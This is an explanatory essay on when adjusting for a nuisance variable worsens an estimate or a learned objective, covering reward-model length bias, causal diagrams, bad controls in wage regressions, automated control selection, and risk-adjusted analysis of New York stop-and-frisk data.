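# When adjusting for a known nuisance variable makes a learned objective worse

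## What it means to adjust for a variable, and what can count as worse

People who compare two chatbot answers tend to prefer the longer one, so a score fitted to their choices rewards length. Engineers who want the score to measure quality adjust it to remove the effect of length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), two established ways of doing this reduced the score's accuracy at picking the answer people had preferred from 62 per cent to 59 and 58 per cent.

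Length is a nuisance variable here, meaning a measured variable that is related to the outcome but that the analyst does not want the result to depend on. Adjusting for it means taking any step meant to cancel its influence. Long before machine learning, economists and epidemiologists "controlled for" age, income or smoking by adding them to a regression, or by comparing only people who are alike in those respects. Engineers later applied the idea to learned objectives, which are scores fitted to data and then used to train, select or judge something else.

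The target quantity of such a score is what the score is supposed to measure. Adjustment often brings a score closer to its target, but it can also remove part of the target along with the nuisance, which is called over-adjustment, or introduce a new distortion. Economists call a variable a bad control if including it moves an estimate away from the target. You can't tell from a correlation between the nuisance variable and the outcome which of these will happen, because very different causal structures can produce the same correlation.

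### Common causes, chains and common effects

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether X affects Y, and has also measured Z. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains when to adjust for Z, using three patterns in which Z can lie on a path between X and Y.

Z may be a common cause, or confounder. People buy more ice cream and swim more in hot weather, so ice cream sales and drownings rise together although neither affects the other. Among days of the same temperature, the correlation disappears. In a less obvious example from the online mathematics magazine Plus, people who live near green space may be healthier because they are richer. Comparing within levels of a confounder removes a false association, and most people who recommend adjustment have this situation in mind.

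Z may instead be a mediator, a link in a causal chain. Setting an alarm makes a person wake early, and waking early makes them catch the train. If the analyst compares only people who woke at seven, those who set an alarm catch the train no more often than those who did not. The alarm looks useless because the comparison holds fixed the waking time, which is how the alarm has its effect.

In the remaining pattern, Z is a common effect, or collider. Suppose that half of 100 restaurants have good food and half have a good location, and that the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations describes 25 restaurants. The 25 with neither advantage close. Of the restaurants still open, all of those in a bad location have good food, compared with half of those in a good location. A diner who looks only at open restaurants will conclude that good locations go with bad food, but the selection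 alone produced that association.

In a linear model, each causal arrow can be given a strength, with all variables scaled to mean zero and variance one. If X affects Y with strength 0.2, and a confounder affects X with strength 0.5 and Y with strength 0.6, the raw slope of Y on X is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Adding the confounder to the regression brings the slope back to 0.2. If X affects Y only through a mediator, with strengths 0.5 and 0.6, the raw slope of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 is already correct, and adding the mediator reduces it to zero.

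Real variables usually fit more than one pattern. A mediator often shares an unmeasured cause with the outcome, which makes it a collider as well. Suppose X affects Z, Z affects Y, and a hidden variable affects both Z and Y, with each effect having strength 0.5. The true effect of X on Y is 0.25, but adjusting for Z yields about −0.17, according to the formula that Cinelli and colleagues derive for this diagram. An analyst who added Z as a plausible control would wrongly conclude that X reduces Y.

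Adjusting for a mediator can also exaggerate an effect, even with no hidden variable involved. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated data in which education lowers smoking, smoking raises the risk of breast cancer, and education raises that risk by other routes. In total, higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points, because it blocked the one route by which education lowers the risk. The simulation is a counterexample to the assumption, common among epidemiologists, that over-adjustment only shrinks an effect towards zero and is therefore a cautious error.

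In the 1990s, Judea Pearl, one of the guide's three authors, set out the back-door criterion, the rule that separates safe adjustments from unsafe ones. A set of variables satisfies it if X affects none of them, directly or indirectly, and if they block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. These paths are the "back doors" through which something other than X's own influence can link X to Y. When the criterion holds, the analyst can compare cases within each level of the adjusted variables, average over the levels according to how common they are, and read the result as the effect of X. Adjusting for a consequence of a mediator or collider partially adjusts for the mediator or collider itself.

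Adjusting for a collider can introduce bias even if the collider was settled before X, so the popular shortcut of adjusting for everything settled before X can fail. Suppose researchers compare only pairs of friends to learn whether one person's civic engagement spreads to another. The friendship came first, but it may be a common effect of the two people's characters, and each person's character also affects their own engagement. Restricting the data to friends then links the two people's engagement even if nothing spreads. Analysts can use the criterion to detect this problem only if they have drawn the causal arrows, which they can't determine from the data alone.

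Even with a correct diagram, adjustment requires overlap, meaning that the cases being compared exist at the same values of the adjusted variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example that answers are rarely both complete and succinct, so data on answers contain little evidence about which of the two qualities readers value. They measured the effect of limited overlap with UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot answers. Their simulated rater gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and they varied how strongly the two correlated in the training data. On new pairs with the same correlation, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3 per cent at a correlation of zero to 67.6 at 0.9. On pairs where the correlation had turned negative, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8. The correlation in UltraFeedback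 as a whole is 0.63, so substantial correlation occurs in real data. Unlimited data would solve the problem, so it is not strictly a failure of identification. But at a correlation of 0.9, holding one quality fixed leaves only 19 per cent of the variance in the other, and the whole estimate has to come from that remainder.

### Forms of adjustment in machine learning

In a regression, "adjusting" usually means adding a term. Machine learning has at least six practices that go by the same name or serve the same purpose.

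- Covariate adjustment puts the nuisance variable into the model beside the other inputs, so that each coefficient describes an effect with the rest held fixed.
- Residual adjustment predicts the score from the nuisance variable and keeps what is left over. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat as the standard case a rule that subtracts from the score a coefficient times the unwanted feature. The coefficient comes from a fixed set of examples, the audit data.
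- Deletion withholds the variable from the model. Other inputs that correlate with it can then serve as stand-in variables and bring it back. A newer variant works inside the network: Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, average a model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, take the difference as the direction that encodes length, and remove that component from every answer. In their tests this reduced length bias with no significant loss of accuracy.
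- Balancing changes the data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes training on constructed pairs of answers, some alike in content and different in length, others alike in length and different in content.
- Forced independence adds a term to the training loss that punishes any remaining relation between score and variable. The term may be a plain correlation, or the success of a second network that tries to guess the variable from the first one's internal state.
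- A penalty charges a fixed price. One recipe, which *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses as a baseline, subtracts 0.001 times the answer's length from the reward. Engineers choose the price; they need not estimate how much of the score length accounts for.

Covariate adjustment and residual adjustment can give different results. Suppose that quality and length are both standardized and correlate at 0.5, and that a score already equals quality. Covariate adjustment gives a coefficient of 1 for quality and 0 for length, so it leaves the score unchanged. Residual adjustment regresses the score on length, which gives a slope of 0.5 because longer answers are better on average here, and then subtracts half of length from the score. If two answers are equally good but one is longer by one standard deviation, the longer one now scores half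 a point lower, so the adjustment has introduced a length bias.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, stated in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), explains the gap. To recover the coefficient that a full regression gives to X, one must first remove from X whatever the other variables predict. Doing the same to the outcome is optional, but residual adjustment often adjusts only the outcome. In the example, regressing the adjusted score on quality gives 0.75, where the full regression gives 1. Accounting researchers encountered this problem independently, because they often computed residuals in one regression and used them as the outcome in another. *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* (Chen, Hribar and Melessa, 2018) showed that the usual version of this procedure yields biased coefficients and standard errors.

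Forced independence requires a score to have zero correlation with length. This excludes the perfect score, which correlates with length at 0.5 because quality does. No score that meets the requirement can correlate with quality above 0.87. The perfect score does meet a different requirement, that length should not matter between equally good answers. I think much of the trouble with adjustment comes from treating these two requirements as the same.

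Balancing the data first avoids the damage in this example. If length and quality do not correlate in the audit data, the fitted slope is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. A fixed penalty lacks this safeguard because its coefficient does not depend on the data. *CoLD* (2025) reports that in mathematical problem-solving, a length penalty alone shortened solutions without making them correct more often, and could lower accuracy. This is probably because the penalty removed useful reasoning steps along with redundant ones.

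### Effects, predictions and scores to optimise

An adjustment that helps with one goal can hurt another. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, use birth weight to separate prediction from causal inference. Birth weight is a good input for predicting which infants will die because it precedes the outcome and is strongly related to it, which is all that prediction requires. But when the goal is to estimate how a mother's smoking affects her infant's risk of death, adjusting for birth weight makes the estimate worse, because smoking itself lowers birth weight. Among low-weight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers.

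Smoking does not protect low-weight babies. A low-weight baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and those causes can be deadlier than smoking. Birth weight is therefore both a mediator and a collider. Including it would have looked better on a check of predictive accuracy.

Whether an adjustment is wrong depends on which causal effect is being estimated. Holding a mediator fixed biases an estimate of the total effect, but it is the right step for estimating the direct effect, the part that does not pass through the mediator, provided that no hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Whether a study of schooling and wages should hold occupation fixed therefore depends on which of these effects it aims to estimate. For this reason, Smit and colleagues insist that over-adjustment exists only relative to a stated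 target.

Another goal is to supply a score for a different system to optimise, and a score that predicts well can still fail at this. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, learned scores from more than 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot movements, then trained robots to maximise those scores. In a feeding task, the score matched 97.6 per cent of unseen comparisons, but the robot trained on it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. In an arm-scratching task, the score matched 92.8 per cent of comparisons, but the robot succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

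The learned feeding score rewarded a small signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute distance. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, so the two measures agreed. Optimisation then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where they disagree completely. Adjustment helped in a related task, in which a robot had to reach for a target. Deleting inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the robot's performance but raised test accuracy only slightly.

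Whether a score has become worse depends on what is measured. In the length experiment, the fall from 62 per cent is a fall in how accurately the score predicts people's choices, and those people favour length. Accuracy could fall because the score no longer rewards length itself, which its designers never wanted it to reward, or because it no longer rewards real quality that happens to come in long answers. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the answers a model produces when trained on the score.

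### How a reward model steers a language model

The scores in question are reward models. A reward model is usually a language model fitted with a small final layer that outputs a single number, and its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical starting point. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

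P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73 per cent. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, but the formula does not include the reason for a choice. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 200 tokens longer (a token is a word or piece of a word). If people choose the longer answer 73 per cent of the time, the best fit scores it one point higher for those 200 tokens, as it would for a real improvement.

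Engineers then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. Left to maximise the score alone, the policy could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average score − β × drift.

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(score / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

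Dividing by a small β magnifies small errors in the reward. Suppose a reward model overrates confident wording by 0.1 points. In a comparison of two otherwise equal answers, that error shifts the predicted preference from 50 per cent to 52.5, which would hardly register in a test of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues use a β of 0.02 in one of their training runs. At that value, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(5), or about 148. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, but it would still shift the policy towards confident answers. Because the policy depends on the size of reward differences, two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

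An adjustment therefore has to hold up on text written after it was fitted. The coefficient in a residual adjustment describes how score and length move together in the audit data. Once the policy starts writing different answers, length may relate differently to quality, confidence or flattery, so the old coefficient may no longer remove the score's reliance on length. Checking the adjusted score on the audit data will not reveal this, because the subtraction always sets the measured reliance on length to zero there. Lamparth and colleagues prove the stronger result that no measure computed on the audit data alone can distinguish a successful adjustment from one that overcorrects or pushes the policy towards another unwanted feature, even if the measure uses the true reward. Their proof also gives the remedy, which is to examine the policy's own answers and track the other features along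 with the adjusted one.

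## Schooling, occupation and wages: the bad control in econometrics

Able people tend to stay in school longer and would probably earn more anyway, so economists who estimate what a year of schooling adds to wages usually control for signs of ability. But by the time they observe wages, schooling has already changed much of what a survey can record, including test scores and jobs.

Griliches and Mason explored the problem for test scores in 1972. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum (1984) took up the general case in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*. Sometimes an analyst lacks an important variable from before the treatment (the cause under study, here schooling) but has one from afterwards. Rosenbaum concluded that no single approach is right for all studies without random assignment, because adjusting only for earlier variables can leave an estimate biased, and so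 can adding later ones.

Economists mostly know the problem from "Making Regression Make Sense", a chapter of Angrist and Pischke's 2009 textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*. They define a bad control as a variable that is itself an outcome of the treatment. Their example is occupation. A college degree helps people get office jobs, so occupation correlates with both education and pay, and a careful analyst might think it should be held fixed.

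### Comparing only office workers

Suppose a coin flip decides who gets a college degree, and half of people have high ability, independently of the coin. The hourly wage is 20 dollars, plus 5 for a degree, plus 10 for high ability. Anyone with a degree or high ability gets an office job, and everyone else does manual work. Degree and ability divide the population into four groups of equal size.

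| Degree | Ability | Job | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Office | 35 |
| Yes | Low | Office | 25 |
| No | High | Office | 30 |
| No | Low | Manual | 20 |

Graduates average 30 dollars and everyone else averages 25. Because degrees are assigned by coin flip, the difference of 5 dollars is the true effect of college. If the analyst controls for occupation, graduates in office jobs still average 30 dollars. But the office workers without a degree all have high ability, so they also average 30, and the estimated effect of college is zero.

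The effect of a degree can't be estimated among manual workers because none of them has one, which is a failure of overlap. A regression with one term for college and one for office work would include the manual workers, but only the office workers would determine its college coefficient, which would also be zero.

All of this error is collider bias. The job adds nothing to the wage in this example, so holding it fixed does not block any of college's effect. Occupation is a common effect of college and ability, and the two are negatively related among office workers because those without a degree needed high ability to get the job. Angrist and Pischke split the comparison into the effect of college on graduates in office jobs, which is 5, plus what those graduates would have earned without a degree (25) minus what office workers without a degree earn (30). If college had no effect on wages,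 the same comparison would show a loss of 5 dollars.

If office work carried its own premium of, say, 4 dollars, controlling for occupation would cause both kinds of error. College would then raise wages by 7 dollars on average: 5 directly, and 2 because it moves half of its students from manual to office work. The comparison among office workers would still give zero. Of the missing 7 dollars, 2 would be over-adjustment, since occupation is now a mediator, and 5 would still be collider bias. The estimate would be zero even though the direct effect is 5 dollars, which is why Angrist and Pischke reject the common reading of such an estimate as the part of the effect "not explained by occupation".

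The analyst could recover the 5 dollars by measuring ability and controlling for that too. Among high-ability office workers, graduates earn 35 dollars and non-graduates earn 30. But in real data, researchers rarely know that they have measured everything that affects both job and pay.

Angrist and Pischke also regress the logarithm of wages on years of schooling in a survey of 2,434 American men. The coefficient is roughly the proportional wage gain per year of schooling. It is 0.132 with no controls, 0.114 with controls for age, race, region and parents' education, and 0.087 after they add the score on a military aptitude test. Adding occupation lowers it to 0.066. Even if the earlier controls had already dealt with ability, this last fall could equally be the share of the return to schooling that comes through better jobs or an artefact of selection, and we cannot tell which from the regression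 output.

### A test score in place of ability

Test scores are a harder case than occupation, which the analyst had no good reason to include. Suppose the analyst wants to control for people's ability before they chose how long to stay in school, but has only their scores from a test taken afterwards, perhaps for a job application. The scores stand in for early ability, but schooling has raised them.

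Angrist and Pischke work out the two errors in a linear model. Let the true gain from a year of schooling be ρ, and let one unit of early ability raise wages by γ. People with an extra year of schooling have δ more units of early ability on average. The late score rises by one unit for each unit of early ability and by π for each year of schooling. Then

estimate without the score = ρ + γδ,

estimate with the score = ρ − γπ.

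The minus sign arises because, if two people have the same late score, the one with less schooling must have had more early ability. That extra ability offsets part of the other person's gain from schooling.

For example, suppose a year of schooling raises wages by 6 per cent, a unit of ability raises them by 10 per cent, δ is 0.3 and π is 0.2. Leaving the score out gives an estimate of 9 per cent for the effect of schooling, and including it gives 4 per cent. The true effect lies between these estimates, so computing both gives the analyst a range that contains it. Angrist and Pischke recommend interpreting the estimates this way when more able people get more schooling.

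When ability and schooling are negatively related, the two estimates no longer bracket the true effect. Suppose the treatment is a remedial course, which weaker students are more likely to take, so that δ is −0.3. Omitting the score now gives an estimate of 3 per cent and including it gives 4 per cent, both below the true 6 per cent.

Noise in the score, which Angrist and Pischke set aside to keep the algebra simple, can also make the bracket fail. If luck on the day of the test accounts for half the variation in scores among people with equal schooling, and the original numbers otherwise hold, controlling for the score has only half as much effect on each bias. It leaves 1.5 points of the confounding and removes 1 point of the real effect, so the estimate is 6.5 per cent. The estimate without the score is still 9 per cent, so a reported range of 6.5 to 9 would exclude the true effect. With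 these values, the bracket holds only if early ability accounts for at least 60 per cent of the variation in scores among people with equal schooling.

Including the noisy score still improved the estimate, reducing its error from 3 points to half a point. A control that schooling affects can therefore be worth including when it is a proxy for a serious confounder, which is consistent with Rosenbaum's refusal to give one rule for all studies.

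### Controls fixed before treatment

Angrist and Pischke conclude from these examples that variables measured before the treatment are generally good controls. Cinelli and colleagues, whose guide presents 18 causal diagrams of good, bad and neutral controls, object that measuring a variable before the treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be a good control.

It is not necessary to exclude every consequence of schooling, because some are harmless to control for and controlling for one kind can help. Suppose schooling leads people to use the internet more, and internet use makes them more likely to answer an online wage survey. Conscientious people are also more likely to answer, and they earn more. The data contain only people who answered, which creates a false link between schooling and conscientiousness. If internet use does not itself affect wages and is the only route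 from schooling to answering, adjusting for it removes that link, even though it is a consequence of schooling.

A disagreement between Pearl and the statistician Donald Rubin produced a well-known example of the opposite case, in which adjusting for an earlier variable does harm. In 2007 Rubin discussed studies of smoking and lung cancer, and Pearl objected to adjusting for seat-belt use. Seat-belt use may reflect a person's attitude to social norms, which also affects smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which also affects their risk of cancer. If the two attitudes are independent, they create no association between smoking and cancer, but comparing only people who wear seat belts creates one, as comparing only friends did for civic engagement. Statisticians call this M-bias because the causal diagram looks like a letter M when the two attitudes are drawn at the top.

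The size of M-bias is easy to work out if all four arrows have the same strength k, all variables have variance one, and smoking has no effect on cancer. Smoking and cancer do not correlate, but each correlates with seat-belt use at k². The standard formula for a regression coefficient with one control then gives

(0 − k² × k²) / (1 − k⁴) = −k⁴ / (1 − k⁴).

The bias is −0.0016 at an arrow strength of 0.2, −0.008 at 0.3 and −0.15 at 0.6. It is tiny unless the arrows are strong, because it passes along all four of them.

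### Bias amplification

An earlier variable can do harm without being a collider at all. Suppose that living near a college leads people to get more schooling, and that it has no other connection with wages. Economists call such a variable an instrumental variable. Let X be schooling, Y the wage, Z closeness to a college and U a hidden confounder such as ability:

X = aZ + cU + noise,

Y = βX + dU + noise.

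Z and U are independent, and X, Z and U each have variance one. Regressing Y on X alone gives β + cd, so the bias from the confounder is cd.

To find the coefficient after adjusting for Z, one first subtracts from X the part that Z predicts, following the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. What is left is X − aZ, which has variance 1 − a². The subtraction does not touch the confounder, so the remainder still has covariance c with U. Its covariance with Y is therefore β(1 − a²) + cd, and dividing by its variance gives

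β + cd / (1 − a²).

If c and d are 0.3 and a is 0.8, adjusting for Z raises the bias from 0.09 to 0.25, because it removes variation in schooling that is unrelated to ability. Ability accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in schooling in the whole population, but 25 per cent among people who live equally close to a college, so schooling is more strongly correlated with ability after the adjustment.

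Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, credits the discovery to Bhattacharya and Vogt and, independently, to Wooldridge. He points out that an instrument closely resembles a confounder, because it precedes the treatment, correlates with both treatment and outcome, and still correlates with the outcome when the treatment is held fixed. In the linear model, an analyst who cannot observe U cannot tell from the data whether Z affects wages directly or only through schooling, since both diagrams can produce the same correlations.

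Many variables affect both schooling and wages. If Z has a direct effect e on wages, the bias without adjustment becomes cd + ae, while the bias with adjustment stays at cd/(1 − a²). With the numbers above, adjusting reduces the bias only if e is larger than 0.2. If Z predicted schooling less strongly, with a at 0.3, an e of 0.03 would be enough. Pearl concludes that analysts should choose controls for their importance to the outcome. His conclusion contradicts advice he found in a 2007 article in a leading medical journal, which was to include any variable that predicts the treatment, whether or not it predicts the outcome.

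Pearl's formula also implies that adjusting for a genuine confounder can increase the bias. If a is 0.3 and e is −0.3, then Z biases the estimate by −0.09 and the hidden confounder biases it by 0.09. The two cancel, so the unadjusted estimate is correct. Adjusting for Z removes its contribution and leaves a bias of about 0.10.

An instrument has better uses than as a control. Dividing its covariance with wages by its covariance with schooling gives aβ/a, or β, with no bias from U. It can also be used to check for hidden confounding. If cd is zero, adjusting for the instrument does not change the schooling coefficient, so a change suggests hidden confounding. Pearl shows that an unchanged coefficient is less informative, because the check does not detect bias from how people entered the sample. The check also requires knowing from outside the data that Z is an instrument.

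### How much this matters in practice

Many statisticians still recommend adjusting for everything measured before treatment. In a 2002 textbook, Rosenbaum saw little or no reason in principle to leave out such a variable. Rubin wrote in 2009 that leaving out an observed variable of this kind was "non-scientific ad hockery". He thought M-bias required a coincidence as unlikely as a cone balancing on its point.

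Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, tested Rubin's position with algebra. They agreed that adjustment is harmful when the M is exact, but doubted that exact cases are common. Income and family background probably shape both attitudes in the seat-belt example, so the attitudes correlate and the unadjusted estimate is biased too. If that correlation and the strengths of the other relevant links are all 0.2, adjusting for seat-belt use reduces the bias by 29 per cent. An attitude to health probably also affects smoking directly, which again favours adjustment.

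They also considered a variable that is both the middle of an M and a confounder. When every arrow has strength 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and 0.0017 with it, because ordinary confounding passes along two arrows and M-bias along four. Adjusting gave the smaller bias over 71 to 75 per cent of the range of possible strengths, depending on which arrows they set equal. These percentages would be probabilities only if every combination of strengths were equally likely, and no one has reason to think so.

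Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the algebra but rejected the conclusion. He compared the bias that adjustment creates in an exact M with the confounding an analyst would hope to remove when the hidden causes correlate. He put the ratio at 21 to 33 per cent for strengths of 0.2 to 0.3, and at 94 to 137 per cent for strengths of 0.6 to 0.7. His formula gives 20 to 30 per cent and 69 to 92 per cent, though his description of the two biases as comparable still holds in the stronger range.

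Pearl also objected that Ding and Miratrix had concentrated on hidden causes that correlate positively and push the control in the same direction. In that case, M-bias and confounding partly cancel. If the signs are opposite, the two biases add up, and adjusting makes the estimate worse at every strength. Pearl saw no reason to expect positive correlations more often than negative ones.

Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, conceded that adjustment hurts in that case, and that M-bias can be large when the variables almost determine one another. But they objected that Pearl's ratio compares a population with independent causes to one with correlated causes, whereas an analyst has to decide whether to adjust within a single population. Within one population, with all strengths at 0.2 and the signs least favorable to adjustment, they found that adjusting increases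 the bias by less than a fifth. The bad case also requires two hidden causes that are positively correlated but push the control in opposite directions. They had found no such case in the published examples they reviewed.

They make the stronger case about whether M-bias is a typical danger in social data, where most correlations are modest. Adjusting for everything can still be unsafe, because a single strong arrow is enough for bias amplification. The factor 1/(1 − a²) is 1.1 when a is 0.3 and 1.3 when a is 0.5, but 2.8 when a is 0.8. Epidemiologists who simulated a yes-or-no exposure found that adjusting for an instrument, or for something close to one, could increase both bias and variance. In most of their scenarios the increase was small compared with the total error, and they advised analysts to prioritize reducing hidden confounding, even at the risk of including an instrument. This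 fits the formula for weak and moderate predictors of treatment, but the formula gives large factors when an analyst picks controls because they predict the treatment very well.

Adjusting for an instrument can have effects in nonlinear models that it cannot have in linear ones. Pearl gives examples in which it reduces bias, and others in which it creates bias where there was none. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) showed that adjusting for an instrument also amplifies bias in a broad class of nonlinear models if the effects run in consistent directions.

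### Letting an algorithm choose the controls

Modern datasets offer hundreds of candidate controls, too many for an economist to argue about one by one, so many researchers let an algorithm choose. One version of double machine learning, a popular method, uses the lasso (a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero) to pick the variables that predict the outcome, and then those that predict the treatment. Finally, it runs an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every variable picked in either step. Searching for predictors of the treatment is meant to catch confounders that are only weakly related to the outcome.

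*Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) tested double machine learning on simulated data with 1,000 cases, 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1. When the ten relevant candidates were real confounders, the method found them and the bias was zero. When the ten were the middle variables of M structures, it selected them too, because they correlated with the treatment, and the estimate was too low by 0.12. A simpler lasso that looked only for predictors of the outcome typically picked five of these ten and did no worse. Searching for predictors of the treatment as well helps when all the candidates are good controls, but here it mostly added bad ones.

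One bad control among the hundred biased the estimate by 5 per cent in the M structure. When the bad control was instead a mediator that shared a hidden cause with the outcome, the bias was 13 per cent of the direct effect. The M-bias is much larger than in Ding and Miratrix's examples because Hünermund and colleagues gave the control a strong link to the treatment, with strengths along the path that multiply to 0.8. Their simulations don't measure how often such variables occur.

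They then turned to the wage gap between American men and women, using data from an earlier study by Blau and Kahn. Blau and Kahn used 50 controls but deliberately left out marital status, which they thought was linked to women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues added marital status to the candidate controls, the algorithm selected it in all six survey years. The estimated gap for 2011 rose from 13.5 per cent in the original regression to 15.0 per cent, and the average increase over the six years was about a tenth. If marriage and wages share hidden causes, as Hünermund and colleagues find plausible, the larger estimate is less accurate. The change alone does not prove this, since adding a good control can also change an estimate.

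Researchers need that judgement however much data they have. Double machine learning assumes that its candidate controls are suitable, and a long list of candidates does not justify that assumption. Algorithms that infer causal diagrams from data can rule some diagrams out, but they usually leave several that fit the data equally well. Hünermund and colleagues would restrict automated selection to a small set of controls that the researcher has already defended, where it can help choose the form of each relationship, such as whether a variable needs a squared term.

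Even the original wage-gap regression holds occupation and industry fixed, so it compares men and women who have similar jobs. If discrimination keeps women out of better-paid occupations, those controls remove part of the disparity from the estimate. Discrimination researchers call this problem included-variable bias.

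## Police stops and searches in New York: controls that hide a disparity

The standard legal example of included-variable bias is Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion. Black workers were less likely to have one, and the company could not show that having one helped anyone do the job. The Court ruled that such a requirement is unlawful, whatever the employer intended.

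According to the Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that a conventional regression controlling for the diploma would find no separate racial impact, even though the complaint was entirely about the diploma requirement.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, build a small model of the case. Half of the employees are black, and half of all employees have a diploma. If race and diploma correlate at −0.4, 30 per cent of black employees and 70 per cent of white employees have one. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion equals their rank in experience, so someone with a diploma and more experience than 80 per cent of colleagues has an 80 per cent chance. Experience is unrelated to race or schooling, so the average employee with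 a diploma has a 50 per cent chance, and the company promotes 15 per cent of black employees and 35 per cent of white employees.

A regression that controls for experience gives the full gap of 20 points, which is half the correlation. If the analyst also controls for the diploma and lets the effect of experience depend on it, the coefficient on race falls to zero.

Zero is the correct answer to the question of disparate treatment, which under US law means intentional discrimination. Managers who ignore race and look only at diplomas are not guilty of it. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The diploma is therefore a good control in a study of disparate treatment but a bad one in a study of disparate impact. In the wage regressions, occupation was a bad control because college affects it. Here, the bias can arise even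 if race does not affect schooling. A correlation between race and diploma is enough, because disparate impact is not a causal effect of race.

### Adjusting for risk alone

Leaving the diploma out of the controls works in Griggs because the Court treated it as irrelevant to the job. Most variables are harder to classify. A diploma probably predicts job performance at least slightly, so an analyst who omits it may blame the employer for a justified difference, while one who controls for it excuses the employer even for giving it too much weight.

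Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, in which a variable counts only to the extent that it predicts what the decision maker is legitimately trying to find out. They developed it on the New York Police Department's stop-and-frisk records. Officers may stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may frisk the person (pat down their outer clothing) if they suspect a weapon. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the department had carried out these stops in a racially discriminatory way. The data cover 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011 and include the time and place of each stop, the person's age, sex and race, the suspected crime, and the officer's reasons.

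The analysis has three steps. First, the researchers trained a model on the stops that led to a frisk, out of roughly one million stops in 2008 and 2009. The model uses everything recorded before the frisk to estimate the chance of finding a weapon. Its inputs include race because a risk estimate that ignores race can be wrong for one group.

They then used the model to assign a risk to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, frisked or not, and fitted a regression with only race and risk in it:

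log-odds of a frisk = race term + a + b × log-odds of carrying a weapon.

The race term measures how much more often officers frisked one group than another at the same risk. The last step tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians under each adjustment.

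| Adjusting for | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The ordinary regression controls for every recorded variable except hair and eye colour, which the researchers excluded as obvious substitutes for race. These controls remove most of the raw disparity. One of them is whether the officer reported "furtive movements", which correlates with race but is a weak predictor of whether someone has a weapon. Controlling for it treats frisks on that ground as justified, just as controlling for the diploma in Griggs treated the diploma requirement as justified. Excluding only the obvious substitutes for race therefore does not solve the problem.

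Adjusting for risk alone makes the disparity larger than it is without any adjustment. An estimated 2.7 per cent of the white people whom officers stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5 per cent of the black people and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic people. If officers had frisked according to risk, they would have frisked the white people they stopped at a higher rate.

The researchers also simulated ten million stops in which the probability of a frisk never depended directly on race. Among people of equal risk, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, relied on factors that predict weapons poorly. In a sample of 100,000 stops, the ordinary regression showed almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close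 to the true figures. The ordinary regression correctly showed no disparate treatment, but it badly underestimated disparate impact.

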